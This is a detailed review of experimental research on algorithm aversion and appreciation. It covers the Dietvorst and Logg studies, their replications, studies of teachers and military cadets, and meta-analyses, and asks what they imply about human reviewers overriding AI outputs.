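| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable | Model | Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictable | Person | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |
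| Unpredictable | Model | Always 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Unpredictable | Person | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The model's average error is half a unit lower than the person's on both tasks. Its felt penalty is also lower on the predictable task, but the person's is lower on the unpredictable task because occasional exact hits more than make up for the large misses.

Chicago Booth reports that people in the experiments became more likely to choose their own predictions as a task became less predictable, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. This held even among people who recognised that the algorithm was better on average. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes the researchers' conclusion that waiting for better technology won't solve the problem. No forecaster can be near-perfect when an outcome is partly random, so even the best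 possible algorithm will disappoint people who expect it to be.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) provides further evidence that people care disproportionately about being exactly right. In one example, a random number generator's outputs have a mean of 3.2 and a median of 4, but the most frequent output is 5. Predicting 3.2 minimises the average squared error and predicting 4 minimises the average absolute error, but 5 is the best guess for someone who mainly wants to be exactly right. Across 16 studies, lay people behaved in several ways that fit this preference, including predicting the most likely outcome.

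Diminishing sensitivity fits these later experiments better than the 2015 ones. It would lead people to choose the human only if they thought the human was more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and in Study 3b they generally thought the opposite. It might explain why a manager adjusts a sales forecast in the hope of getting it exactly right, but it seems less relevant to a yes-or-no decision, such as a dermatologist's judgement of whether a lesion is cancerous, because the errors don't vary in size.

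Another of Dietvorst's findings may explain why people bet against a model that they think is better. Chicago Booth describes a study in which participants learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, and stuck with human forecasting even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people use human judgement by default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. For example, someone who wants 95% accuracy would reject a model that is right 80% of the time and rely on their own judgement, which is right 70% of the time.

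### How far the experiments apply to reviewers

The lab participants were 21 to 24 years old on average, and the others were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. No professional reviewers took part. Participants had at most 15 trial forecasts to learn an unfamiliar job, and at most a few dollars depended on their choice.

The choice also differed from overriding, where a reviewer at work sees the case and the AI output, and can accept one output and reject the next. In the MBA studies, participants had to use one forecaster for all ten paid forecasts. In the airline studies, they chose for only one forecast, but still before seeing the state in question. The experiments measured only general willingness to use the model, so they don't show whether seeing errors would make reviewers less selective about which outputs they override.

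According to *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting, researchers have traditionally measured aversion by asking people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's. The study uses a different approach. An all-or-nothing choice can make people look more averse than they are, because someone who would happily average the two forecasts may keep their own if they have to pick one. Later experiments let people adjust the model's forecast instead.

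The control groups did not avoid the model. In Study 3b, 54% of the control group chose the model over their own judgement without any evidence of how well it performed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) accurately describes aversion as "especially pronounced" after people have seen an algorithm err.

### Replications and conflicting results

Reanalysing the Study 3b data confirmed the published result, but a reanalysis only checks the original calculations. There are few direct replications with new participants. *Replication report resources*, a teaching guide that uses the 2015 paper as its example, identifies only one published replication. Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated Study 3b and found an effect of similar size. In that experiment, 67% of people chose the model without seeing any forecasts, and 47% chose it after seeing both their own forecasts and the model's.

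Another group in the replication had only 12 seconds for each forecast, and 56% of them chose the model after seeing both its forecasts and their own. Time pressure had lowered their confidence in their own forecasts but not changed their confidence in the model. In Study 2, too, people's confidence in themselves changed their choice, while their view of the model stayed about the same.

Some findings that look like failures to replicate the 2015 effect concern a different claim. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. This is evidence about aversion in the loose sense of a general preference for human advice. People could abandon algorithms after seeing them err, as in the 2015 effect, without having that preference.

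*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, is a more direct challenge. The study followed 87 people through successive forecasts after an otherwise good adviser had given bad advice, and the results did not confirm algorithm aversion. But a sample that size could easily miss an effect as small as the airline one. The plan for repeating Study 3b in *Replication report resources* calls for at least about 500 people in total, and preferably 1,000, although the two designs differ, so these numbers aren't a strict standard.

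The size of the errors that people see also matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments in which participants learned about a forecaster's previous error. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. This is reassuring because it means people do respond to performance. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledged that some advantage must be large enough to make people stay with the algorithm, although in the airline task, having about half the human error was not enough.

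More experience can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* summarises a 2021 study by Filiz and others in which people did similar paid tasks repeatedly, with regular feedback. They became better at judging the limits of their own ability and used the algorithm more often. In the 2015 experiments, people learned about the model's errors from feedback but little about their own. They may learn about both when they get enough feedback and have money at stake each time.

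### Why high trust can lead to a sharper fall

The 2015 experiments suggest that a person can favour an algorithm at first and turn against it later. They don't show this directly, because the people who chose the model without seeing it perform and those who rejected it after seeing it perform were in different groups. But people were assigned to the groups at random, and the groups should therefore have started with similar views, so some of the people who rejected the model would presumably have chosen it if they had never seen it make forecasts.

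Participants in the 2021 replication started with more trust in the model. The share choosing it fell by 20 points, from 67% to 47%, compared with 12 points, from 54% to 42%, in the matching groups of Study 3b. Even after the larger drop, people were slightly more willing to use the model than in the original. This is what we'd expect if people were starting to assume that algorithms work well without having much evidence about any particular one, though two experiments are too few to infer a trend.

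How far trust in an AI system should fall after an error depends on how much evidence that trust rests on. Suppose two people both think a system is right 90% of the time. One has only heard good things about it, and gives this impression as much weight as two observed cases. The other has seen it get 900 out of 1,000 cases right. If the system gets the next case wrong and each person averages that case in, the first person's estimate falls to 60% (1.8 out of 3) and the second person's to 89.9% (900 out of 1,001).

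If the first person is 70% accurate, one error is enough to make them stop using a system that is better than they are, even though they are not being irrational. Participants in the 2015 experiments were closer to the first person, since they had high expectations and at most 15 cases to test them on. A reviewer who has used the same system for years and knows its record should react less to one more mistake. But many reviewers never find out which outputs were right, so they could stay in the first person's position for a long time.

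## 2019: Lay people follow algorithmic advice, professionals discount it

The 2015 experiments made people choose between a model's forecasts and a person's. In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues instead measured weight on advice. Everyone who answered a given question saw the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of other people's answers and averaging is a simple algorithm. Averaging also tends to make advice more accurate.

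### Four comparisons with lay people

In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph. The true answer was 164 pounds and the advice was 163. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end up at 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

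Three more experiments made the same comparison.

| Experiment | What people estimated | Participants | Human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | A person's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B | Chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C | How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
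| 2 | A person's weight | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The gap is between 0.12 and 0.16 each time, even for romantic attraction, where you might expect people to give little weight to an algorithm's advice. In Experiment 2, another 52 people chose their adviser before seeing any advice, and 39 chose the algorithm over another participant.

In Experiment 1D, 119 academic researchers predicted the results of Experiment 1C, with a better chance of winning $100 if they were accurate. On average, they expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people had given it less. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students. Many researchers evidently believed in aversion in the loose sense, perhaps partly because other papers often cited the 2015 experiments as evidence for it.

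The human advisers in all four comparisons were ordinary participants, so people may have followed the algorithm because they expected it to be more accurate, not because they like machines. Someone who reads that "an algorithm" predicted a song's chart position may imagine a program built on years of chart data, and it would be sensible to trust that more than 275 amateurs.

People seem to respond differently when the human advice comes from an expert. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, 2017), an earlier working paper from the same project, reported that participants preferred an expert to an algorithm whatever the subject. A doctor who doubts an AI system's output will usually think of asking another doctor, and even lay people may not prefer the algorithm when the alternative is a doctor.

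Lay people can also favour an algorithm's advice over a person's and still underuse it more. In the experiment with 314 people's estimates, participants gave the algorithm's advice 0.66 less weight than was ideal, compared with 0.26 less for one person's advice.

### Choosing between the algorithm and oneself

In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues reused the 2015 task of ranking US states by airline passengers, but only the version in which participants had not seen any forecasts. The 403 participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves.

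Self-preference seems to explain the 22-point difference. Participants rated their own estimate higher than other people rated a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53). Dislike of the algorithm can't account for the difference, because both groups had the same algorithm and about the same confidence in it (3.80 when the alternative was another participant and 3.72 when it was themselves).

Among participants whose alternative was their own estimate, 34% rejected the algorithm, compared with 12% of those whose alternative was a stranger's estimate. If everyone who would choose a stranger's estimate over the algorithm's would also choose their own, about two thirds of the rejections in the first group happened only because the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Without the second group, researchers could easily have attributed all 34% to algorithm aversion.

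Overconfidence is probably only part of the reason. On average, people in the first group were much more confident in the algorithm than in themselves, yet a third still chose themselves. Some presumably thought they would be more accurate, but others may have wanted to do the task themselves, or to have only themselves to blame if the answer was wrong. Logg and colleagues cite work by Woolley and Risen in which people followed their intuition even though they recognised that another judgement was more likely to be correct.

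### The national security professionals

The claim that professionals discount algorithmic advice rests on Experiment 4. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people through national security mailing lists, most of them US government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 Mechanical Turk workers. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and that the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017.

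The advice on the three events was the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it came from the tournament's forecasters, others that it came from an algorithm. The human source was rather better than in the earlier experiments, though the human advice on the photograph question was still attributed to "another person".

The main analysis included the 61 professionals and 282 lay people who answered all four questions. It had three main results:

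- Across both groups, people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice (d = 0.29, where d is the size of a difference in standard deviations).
- Professionals gave less weight to advice than lay people did (p < .001, d = 0.60).
- The algorithm label made less difference to professionals than to lay people (p = .025, d = 0.23).

The paper charts the weights by group and source without printing the numbers, but it reports that professionals heavily discounted advice from all sources, giving it less weight than the 0.30 typical in research on advice-taking.

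Only the third result concerns professionals' attitude to algorithms in particular, and it is hard to interpret. It is an interaction, which compares the gap between the two labels in one group with the same gap in the other. Several quite different attitudes could produce it, as the weights below illustrate. The lay figures match those from Experiment 2, and the rest are invented.

| Possible pattern | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice | Gap |
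| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay people | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Professionals who take 40% as much of any advice | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Professionals who ignore the label | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Professionals who are averse to algorithms | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

All three kinds of professional have a smaller gap than the lay people, so each would produce an interaction in the direction seen in the experiment. The first kind favours algorithms in the same proportion as lay people do, and their gap is smaller only because they respond less to any advice.

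Telling these patterns apart would require comparing the two labels among professionals alone, and the paper reports no such test. The test would also have been weak. If the 61 professionals were split evenly between the labels, the difference would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The difference among lay people in Experiment 1A was 0.42 standard deviations.

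The groups differed far more in how much they discounted advice of any kind, which is called self-preference in this subject. Lawyers have shown the same tendency with no algorithm involved. Logg and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jacobson and others in which attorneys estimating jury verdicts gave less weight to a second opinion than law students did.

NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), which summarises a talk by Logg, states that the professionals in Experiment 4 relied less on algorithmic advice than average citizens did and that this hurt their accuracy. The paper's own abstract says much the same. This is correct, but a reader who doesn't know that the professionals also discounted human advice will probably take it as evidence of algorithm aversion.

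At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (2018), the psychologist Adam Waytz said that people distrust an algorithm more when they are experts in its subject, and suggested that reducing overconfidence might increase their trust. Overconfidence would explain why the professionals discounted both sources, but Experiment 4 can't confirm this. Some of them may have had good reasons to trust their own view of sanctions policy over that of an anonymous crowd. They had no such reason to ignore advice about a photograph, but the main analysis pools all four questions, so it doesn't separate justified confidence from a general habit of discounting advice.

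It's also unclear how much of the difference between the groups is due to expertise. The professionals were almost all men (67 of 70) and seven years older on average, while the lay group was about half women. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the groups probably differed in many ways. The professionals weren't all regular forecasters. They rated how often they made forecasts for their job at 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day), compared with 2.3 for the lay group.

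### Whether discounting the advice cost accuracy

Logg and colleagues also report that discounting the algorithm's advice made professionals less accurate than lay people. They scored the three probability forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is

$$\text{Brier score} = 2(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice had a human label. When it had the algorithm label, lay people were more accurate, and the interaction was again only just significant (p = .042).

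The weak point is the advice itself.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Score of the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 cars | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Sanctions over a cyber attack or espionage | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| UK formally starts leaving the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |
| Average | | | 0.68 |

Someone who adopted all of the advice would have scored 0.68, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time. On the sanctions question, anyone who started above 12% lost accuracy by moving towards the advice. If lay people did better because they took more advice, they must have gained enough on the other two questions to offset that loss.

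That is possible, but it depends on their first forecasts. Someone who started at 60%, 40% and 40%, in the order of the table, would have scored 0.72 on average, and moving halfway to the advice on each question would have improved this to 0.66. For someone who started at 50%, 50% and 80%, the same adjustment would have worsened the score from 0.36 to 0.47. A professional who had followed British politics closely could well have been like the second forecaster.

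The scores also depend heavily on luck. The sanctions came on 29 December 2016, and if they had come a few days later, the average score of the advice would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.68. Tesla fell short of 80,000 by only 3,770 cars. A 12% forecast isn't necessarily bad just because the event happened. Recruiting more participants wouldn't have reduced the role of luck, because they would all have been scored on the same three events.

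Still, ignoring an average of many forecasts is usually a mistake. On the photograph question, for example, which the accuracy analysis left out, the advice was one pound off, so nearly everyone who gave it little weight lost some accuracy. The professionals' habit of discounting advice seems likely to make them less accurate over many questions, but the three scored forecasts are poor evidence of this.

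### How the results fit with those of 2015

The two papers are compatible because participants in these experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The 2015 control groups, who hadn't seen the model perform, didn't avoid it either.

Logg and colleagues argue that how people respond to algorithmic advice before they get any feedback is important in its own right, since many decisions never produce clear feedback. An employer doesn't find out how a rejected applicant would have done, and some forecasts take decades to check.

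Neither paper tested professionals who had seen an algorithm err, although most people who review AI outputs for a living have. Professionals who already give all advice little weight have less trust to lose, so an error might change their behaviour less than a lay person's. But it could also give them a reason to stop using the algorithm altogether.

### Teachers

Studies of teachers come fairly close to repeating the test with another profession. Kaufmann and Budescu (2019), in *Algorithm Aversion by Teachers?*, asked 164 Swiss teachers which student should get extra maths tutoring. Some received a recommendation from a school counsellor and others from a computerised expert model. Teachers picked the recommended student 62% of the time when the advice came from the counsellor and 56% when it came from the model. These groups had only 38 and 31 teachers, so the difference could easily be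 due to chance.

This experiment counted how often teachers picked the recommended student, including cases where they would have picked that student anyway, so it didn't measure weight on advice. Still, as in Experiment 4, the source of the advice made at most a modest difference to how professionals used it.

The source mattered much more when teachers had to ask for advice. In a second experiment, 99 working teachers and 63 trainees could consult the counsellor, the model, both or neither. They asked for no advice in 72% of the tasks. When working teachers consulted only one source, they chose the counsellor in 65 of 78 cases (83%). Kaufmann and Budescu interpret this as a preference for human advice. It is clearer evidence of aversion in the loose sense than anything in Experiment 4.

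It doesn't show that being a professional causes aversion. Trainees chose the counsellor almost as often (81%), and Kaufmann's (2021) *Algorithm appreciation or aversion?* also found that trainees and working teachers preferred human advice to a similar extent. If experience on the job made people averse to algorithms, working teachers should have shown a stronger preference for human advice. The counsellor was also a specialist, and the lay people in Logg's working paper preferred experts to algorithms too. Teachers may have thought that a counsellor had knowledge of students that a model lacked. Kaufmann found that working teachers knew little about expert models but thought these models would give better advice than people on certain kinds of tasks.

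## 2019 to 2026: Explaining why the experiments disagree

By 2019, some careful experiments had found that people preferred algorithms, and others that people avoided them. Part of the disagreement is over what "algorithm aversion" means. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025), a law review article, uses the term for people's preference for human forecasters even though algorithms generally outperform them. It also describes "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about which is better. Unlike the strict definition, neither of these requires that people have seen an algorithm make a mistake.

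Writers might use "algorithm aversion" to describe a patient who would rather see a doctor than a computer, a manager who ignores a forecast she knows is better than her own, and a trader who drops a model after one bad week. But the patient may not know which is more accurate, the manager may just like making her own decisions, and only the trader is reacting to an error. If few people in an experiment behave like the patient, we still know little about how many would behave like the trader.

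Some results still conflict after allowing for this. Researchers have tried to explain these conflicts by differences in the type of task, the human the algorithm is compared with, how people's reactions are measured, and what people know about the algorithm's performance.

### The kind of task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four lab experiments with more than 1,400 people and two field studies with more than 56,000, all online. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary for managers, they suggest that consumers expect algorithms to be worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion.

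How subjective a task seems can change. According to Boston University's summary of one study, people clicked on advertisements for algorithmic dating advice more often when the advertisement argued that quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. The study measured real behaviour, but clicking is a small commitment, and someone who clicks may still ignore the advice.

But Logg and colleagues also asked about dating, and their participants still gave more weight to the algorithm. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert*, point out that even on the most objective tasks, Castelo and colleagues' participants were at best indifferent between the algorithm and the human. So the kind of task may affect how strong aversion is, but it can't explain why other experiments found appreciation.

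Hou and Jung also tested the task explanation. They compared analytical questions, which had measurable answers, such as how much purple there was in a mixed colour, with creative questions, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. In their first experiment, the type of question made no difference to how far people followed the algorithm or the human. In the second, people clearly preferred human experts on the analytical questions but not on the creative ones, which is the reverse of what Castelo and colleagues would predict. However, the difference between the two types of question fell just short of significance in a more cautious analysis. The test was also imperfect because even the creative questions asked for a prediction about other people, which can be right or wrong.

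The task explanation may work better for experts, who have definite views about what their work requires. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* studied expert investors and found that AI advice to invest had no significant effect on their evaluations. The investors thought that a sound recommendation to invest had to draw partly on tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words), and that AI couldn't use such knowledge effectively. AI advice to invest prompted them to check the investment against their own tacit criteria, and they often disagreed with the advice. They were more willing to accept AI advice against investing, and human advice did not produce the same asymmetry.

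The investors' doubts depended on what the AI recommended. If the AI is good at spotting promising investments, its users will lose most of that benefit by overriding its advice to invest, even though they still follow its advice not to.

### Feeling unique

In 2019, Longoni and others suggested a related explanation, that patients resist medical AI because they see their own case as unique and doubt that a machine will take this into account. Hou and Jung list the first of Longoni's studies, which compared a physician with "a computer", among those that found aversion.

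Jackson Lu, who co-wrote a later review of this literature, makes a similar argument in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). He says people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from other people, and feel that AI can't do this even when it has learned from a lot of data.

But this explains how people react to decisions about themselves. A patient may want personal attention, and that preference can be reasonable even if the computer is more accurate. A doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis isn't worried about being treated as a number. She may still override it because she thinks her patient is an exception, but that is a belief about the case, and we can ask whether such beliefs are usually right.

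### Who the human is

Hou and Jung noticed that earlier studies finding aversion usually compared the algorithm with a doctor, an expert or "a very well qualified person", while those finding appreciation usually compared it with other participants. They then tried to produce both results by changing only the descriptions.

In each experiment, participants answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, saw a suggestion and gave a final answer. The suggestion was the participant's first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so it contained no useful information. The only systematic difference between the human and machine suggestions was the label.

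In the first experiment, the sources were an AI system and another online worker, and both had supposedly scored higher than most people in an earlier study. In the second, one source was an algorithm that combined several online workers' answers, and the other was a group of experts in art education and creativity.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Weight on machine's suggestion | Weight on human suggestion |
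| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system against online worker | 47 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Combined workers' answers against experts | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The new descriptions turned appreciation into aversion of about the same size. Participants also rated each source's expertise, and once Hou and Jung accounted for these ratings, it no longer mattered whether the source was human. This fits the idea that people follow whichever adviser seems more competent. But participants gave the ratings after using the suggestions, so some may have rated a source highly because they had just followed it.

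A third experiment, with 129 participants in the analysis, compared six descriptions.

| Source | Description | Weight on suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Group of experienced experts | 0.69 |
| Machine | AI that scored higher than most participants | 0.61 |
| Machine | Computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Machine | Algorithm combining online workers' answers | 0.51 |
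| Human | Person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Human | Online worker who scored higher than most participants | 0.41 |

A researcher who compared only the AI with the online worker would have reported appreciation, and one who compared only the combined answers with the experts would have reported aversion. The choice of human source made a much larger difference (0.28) than the choice of machine (0.10). People gave the high-scoring worker no more weight than someone picked at random, which suggests that they responded more to the kind of person than to a stated record.

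The samples were small. Using rules they had set in advance, Hou and Jung dropped about two thirds of the people they recruited, mainly for careless answers. In the third experiment, only the differences between the experts and the two other humans remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The reversal between the first two experiments is better evidence, though it comes from 83 people.

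### What researchers measure

The same person can look averse to algorithms in one experiment and appreciative of them in another. Suppose someone moves 40% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards a colleague's. By the measure used in 2019, they appreciate algorithms. If they have to bet on either their own estimate or the algorithm's, as in 2015, they will probably choose their own, since they still give it 60% of the weight. The researcher will then count them as having rejected the algorithm.

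Attitudes are even less direct evidence of overriding, because people can say they distrust AI and still take its advice, or praise it and ignore its advice. A study of whether people would be comfortable with an AI doctor may find a large effect, but that effect doesn't show what a doctor will do with an AI's diagnosis.

### What people know about the algorithm's performance

Telling people how accurate an algorithm is can have a different effect from letting them watch it work. Hou and Jung describe nine studies by Bigman and Gray (2018), most of which found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions. In the ninth, participants learned that a doctor had a success rate of 75% and a computer system 95%, and they preferred the computer.

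In the 2015 experiments, people who watched a better model make forecasts became less willing to use it. Several things could explain the difference from the ninth study. People who are given success rates can see directly which option is better, while people who watch individual forecasts have to work this out from a series of misses. The computer in the ninth study also made a fifth as many errors as the doctor, a bigger advantage than the model had in 2015. And the human alternative was a stranger, whereas most of the 2015 participants could choose their own forecasts.

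This suggests that reviewers who know a system's overall record will override it less than reviewers who mostly remember its mistakes. Many reviewers are probably in the second group, because people discuss errors that cause trouble but usually not correct outputs.

### Averages over hundreds of studies

Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to combine these explanations in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 442 results from 163 earlier studies with 82,078 participants. They classified decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether they think the decision requires personal treatment.

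Where people saw AI as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary, they preferred AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). If responses are roughly normally distributed, a random person judging the AI would be more favourable than a random person judging the human about 58% of the time in the first case and about 36% in the second. According to MIT, people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large datasets, and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

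Qin and colleagues' supplement gives separate results for four kinds of decision, after leaving out eight outlying results. The last column shows the range in which 80% of similar studies should fall.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average d | Expected range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
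| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Unsurprisingly, people prefer AI when they think it is better. The second row is more informative because people preferred a human even though they saw AI as more capable. But that result comes from only 14 samples, the fewest of the four rows. The ranges are also so wide that, even in the first row, about one in five similar studies should find some aversion, so this framework is only a rough guide to any particular workplace.

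The supplement also weakens the simplest version of the task explanation. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate how emotional and how analytical each decision was. Where people saw AI as more capable, the average was slightly positive for both emotional (0.18) and unemotional decisions (0.07). Where they didn't, it was about −0.5 for both. Knowing whether a task involves emotions seems to add little once you know whether people think the AI is good at it.

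Qin and colleagues report several other patterns, known as moderators:

- Appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body.
- It was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.
- It was stronger when different participants judged the AI and the human than when the same participants judged both.
- It was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use.

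These findings come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, so they don't establish causes. The result about robots looks especially doubtful. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that people responded most negatively to robots and other embodied AI. The two reviews cover different sets of studies, and robots differ widely in what they do, from serving dinner to driving a car.

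Zehnle and colleagues found a small aversion on average (d = −0.21). It was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management, and weaker in more realistic studies. It has declined over time, particularly in people's judgements of AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) similarly concluded from 287 results covering over 119,000 people that reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing.

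Qin and colleagues' 2025 review lists no articles dated after 2022, so it offers little evidence about how people react to recent language models.

The averages are also weak evidence about wrongful overrides. Most of the participants were consumers or other lay people. Qin and colleagues' list includes studies of restaurant customers, news readers and job applicants, but few of professionals deciding whether to accept an output. Li and colleagues define acceptance to include favourable attitudes and the decision to start using AI, before it becomes part of someone's routine, whereas a reviewer whose employer has already installed the system is past that stage.

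Few of the studies record whether rejecting the AI was a mistake. A customer's preference for a human waiter, for example, isn't a mistake. Average aversion could also fall to zero while reviewers continued to reject AI outputs in the wrong cases, because an average preference doesn't measure how well people choose which outputs to reject.

### Cadets and target identification

Military target identification is closer to a reviewer's work, since there is a right answer and a person has to decide whether to accept a system's recommendation. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct one in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had identified as civilian.

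They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from the nine-country survey in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that its source had been tested extensively, and others read that testing was still under way.

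The source made almost no difference to the cadets, who changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with an AI and 6.1% with a human analyst. Information about testing affected them more, and they changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the well-tested source and 4.6% with the other. The public changed their answers nearly twice as often as the cadets did, and neither the source nor the testing made a significant difference to them.

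Cadets were also less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. On the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of AI rounds and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all AI rounds, including those where the advice was right. In a model limited to rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

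Cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, perhaps because of their training, although they say they can't prove the cause. But cadets also changed their answers about half as often overall, so they may simply have taken less advice. That would fit a preference for their own judgement, like that of Logg and colleagues' national security professionals, who discounted human and algorithmic advice alike.

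The cadets had some reason to trust themselves. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets were also surveyed three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion as not following correct AI advice. They report the same amount of it in both groups, 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

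The cadets' count of rejections almost certainly includes many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 260 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. If all 229 were real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice. That isn't plausible for people who got 77% right in practice, even allowing for the time limit. We therefore can't tell from these figures how often either group wrongly overrode the AI.

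The AI in this experiment was also no better than chance, since its recommendations were right or wrong at random. Someone who could identify the aircraft would have done best to ignore the AI, though participants couldn't have known this. The experiment therefore didn't test whether trained people override a system that is more accurate than they are.

Cadets' opinions of AI also did not predict how they treated its advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of about 27 points. Yet cadets followed the AI at least as often as they followed the human analyst.

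The study "Black Box Warfare", in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid, had a different result. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage.

The stakes may explain the difference. Labelling a picture of an aircraft has no consequences, but approving a simulated strike could kill civilians in the scenario. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. This caution may be reasonable, because wrongly approving a strike can be much worse than wrongly cancelling one.

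### What to expect from a trained reviewer

Perceived competence is probably the most useful of these explanations for predicting what a reviewer will do. In the lay experiments that found appreciation, the alternative to the algorithm was usually an amateur, but for a trained reviewer the alternative is their own judgement or a respected colleague's. That should lead to more overriding than those experiments suggest. Self-preference also makes overriding more likely.

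The same explanation predicts the opposite if reviewers come to see the AI as the better expert. In Hou and Jung's experiments, labels alone changed how far people followed worthless suggestions. Reviewers could therefore override a system with an impressive reputation less often than its accuracy justifies, and so make more wrongful acceptances. The decline in aversion over time also suggests fewer overrides, at least by new reviewers who bring the general public's attitudes to the job.

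Beliefs about the task are more useful for predicting which outputs a reviewer will override. Like the investors, reviewers will probably resist recommendations that seem to need know-how the AI lacks, and accept others from the same system. This makes them more selective if they are right about the AI's weaknesses. If they are wrong, or the AI has improved since they formed their opinion, their wrongful overrides will cluster in one kind of case, even though the overall override rate may look normal.

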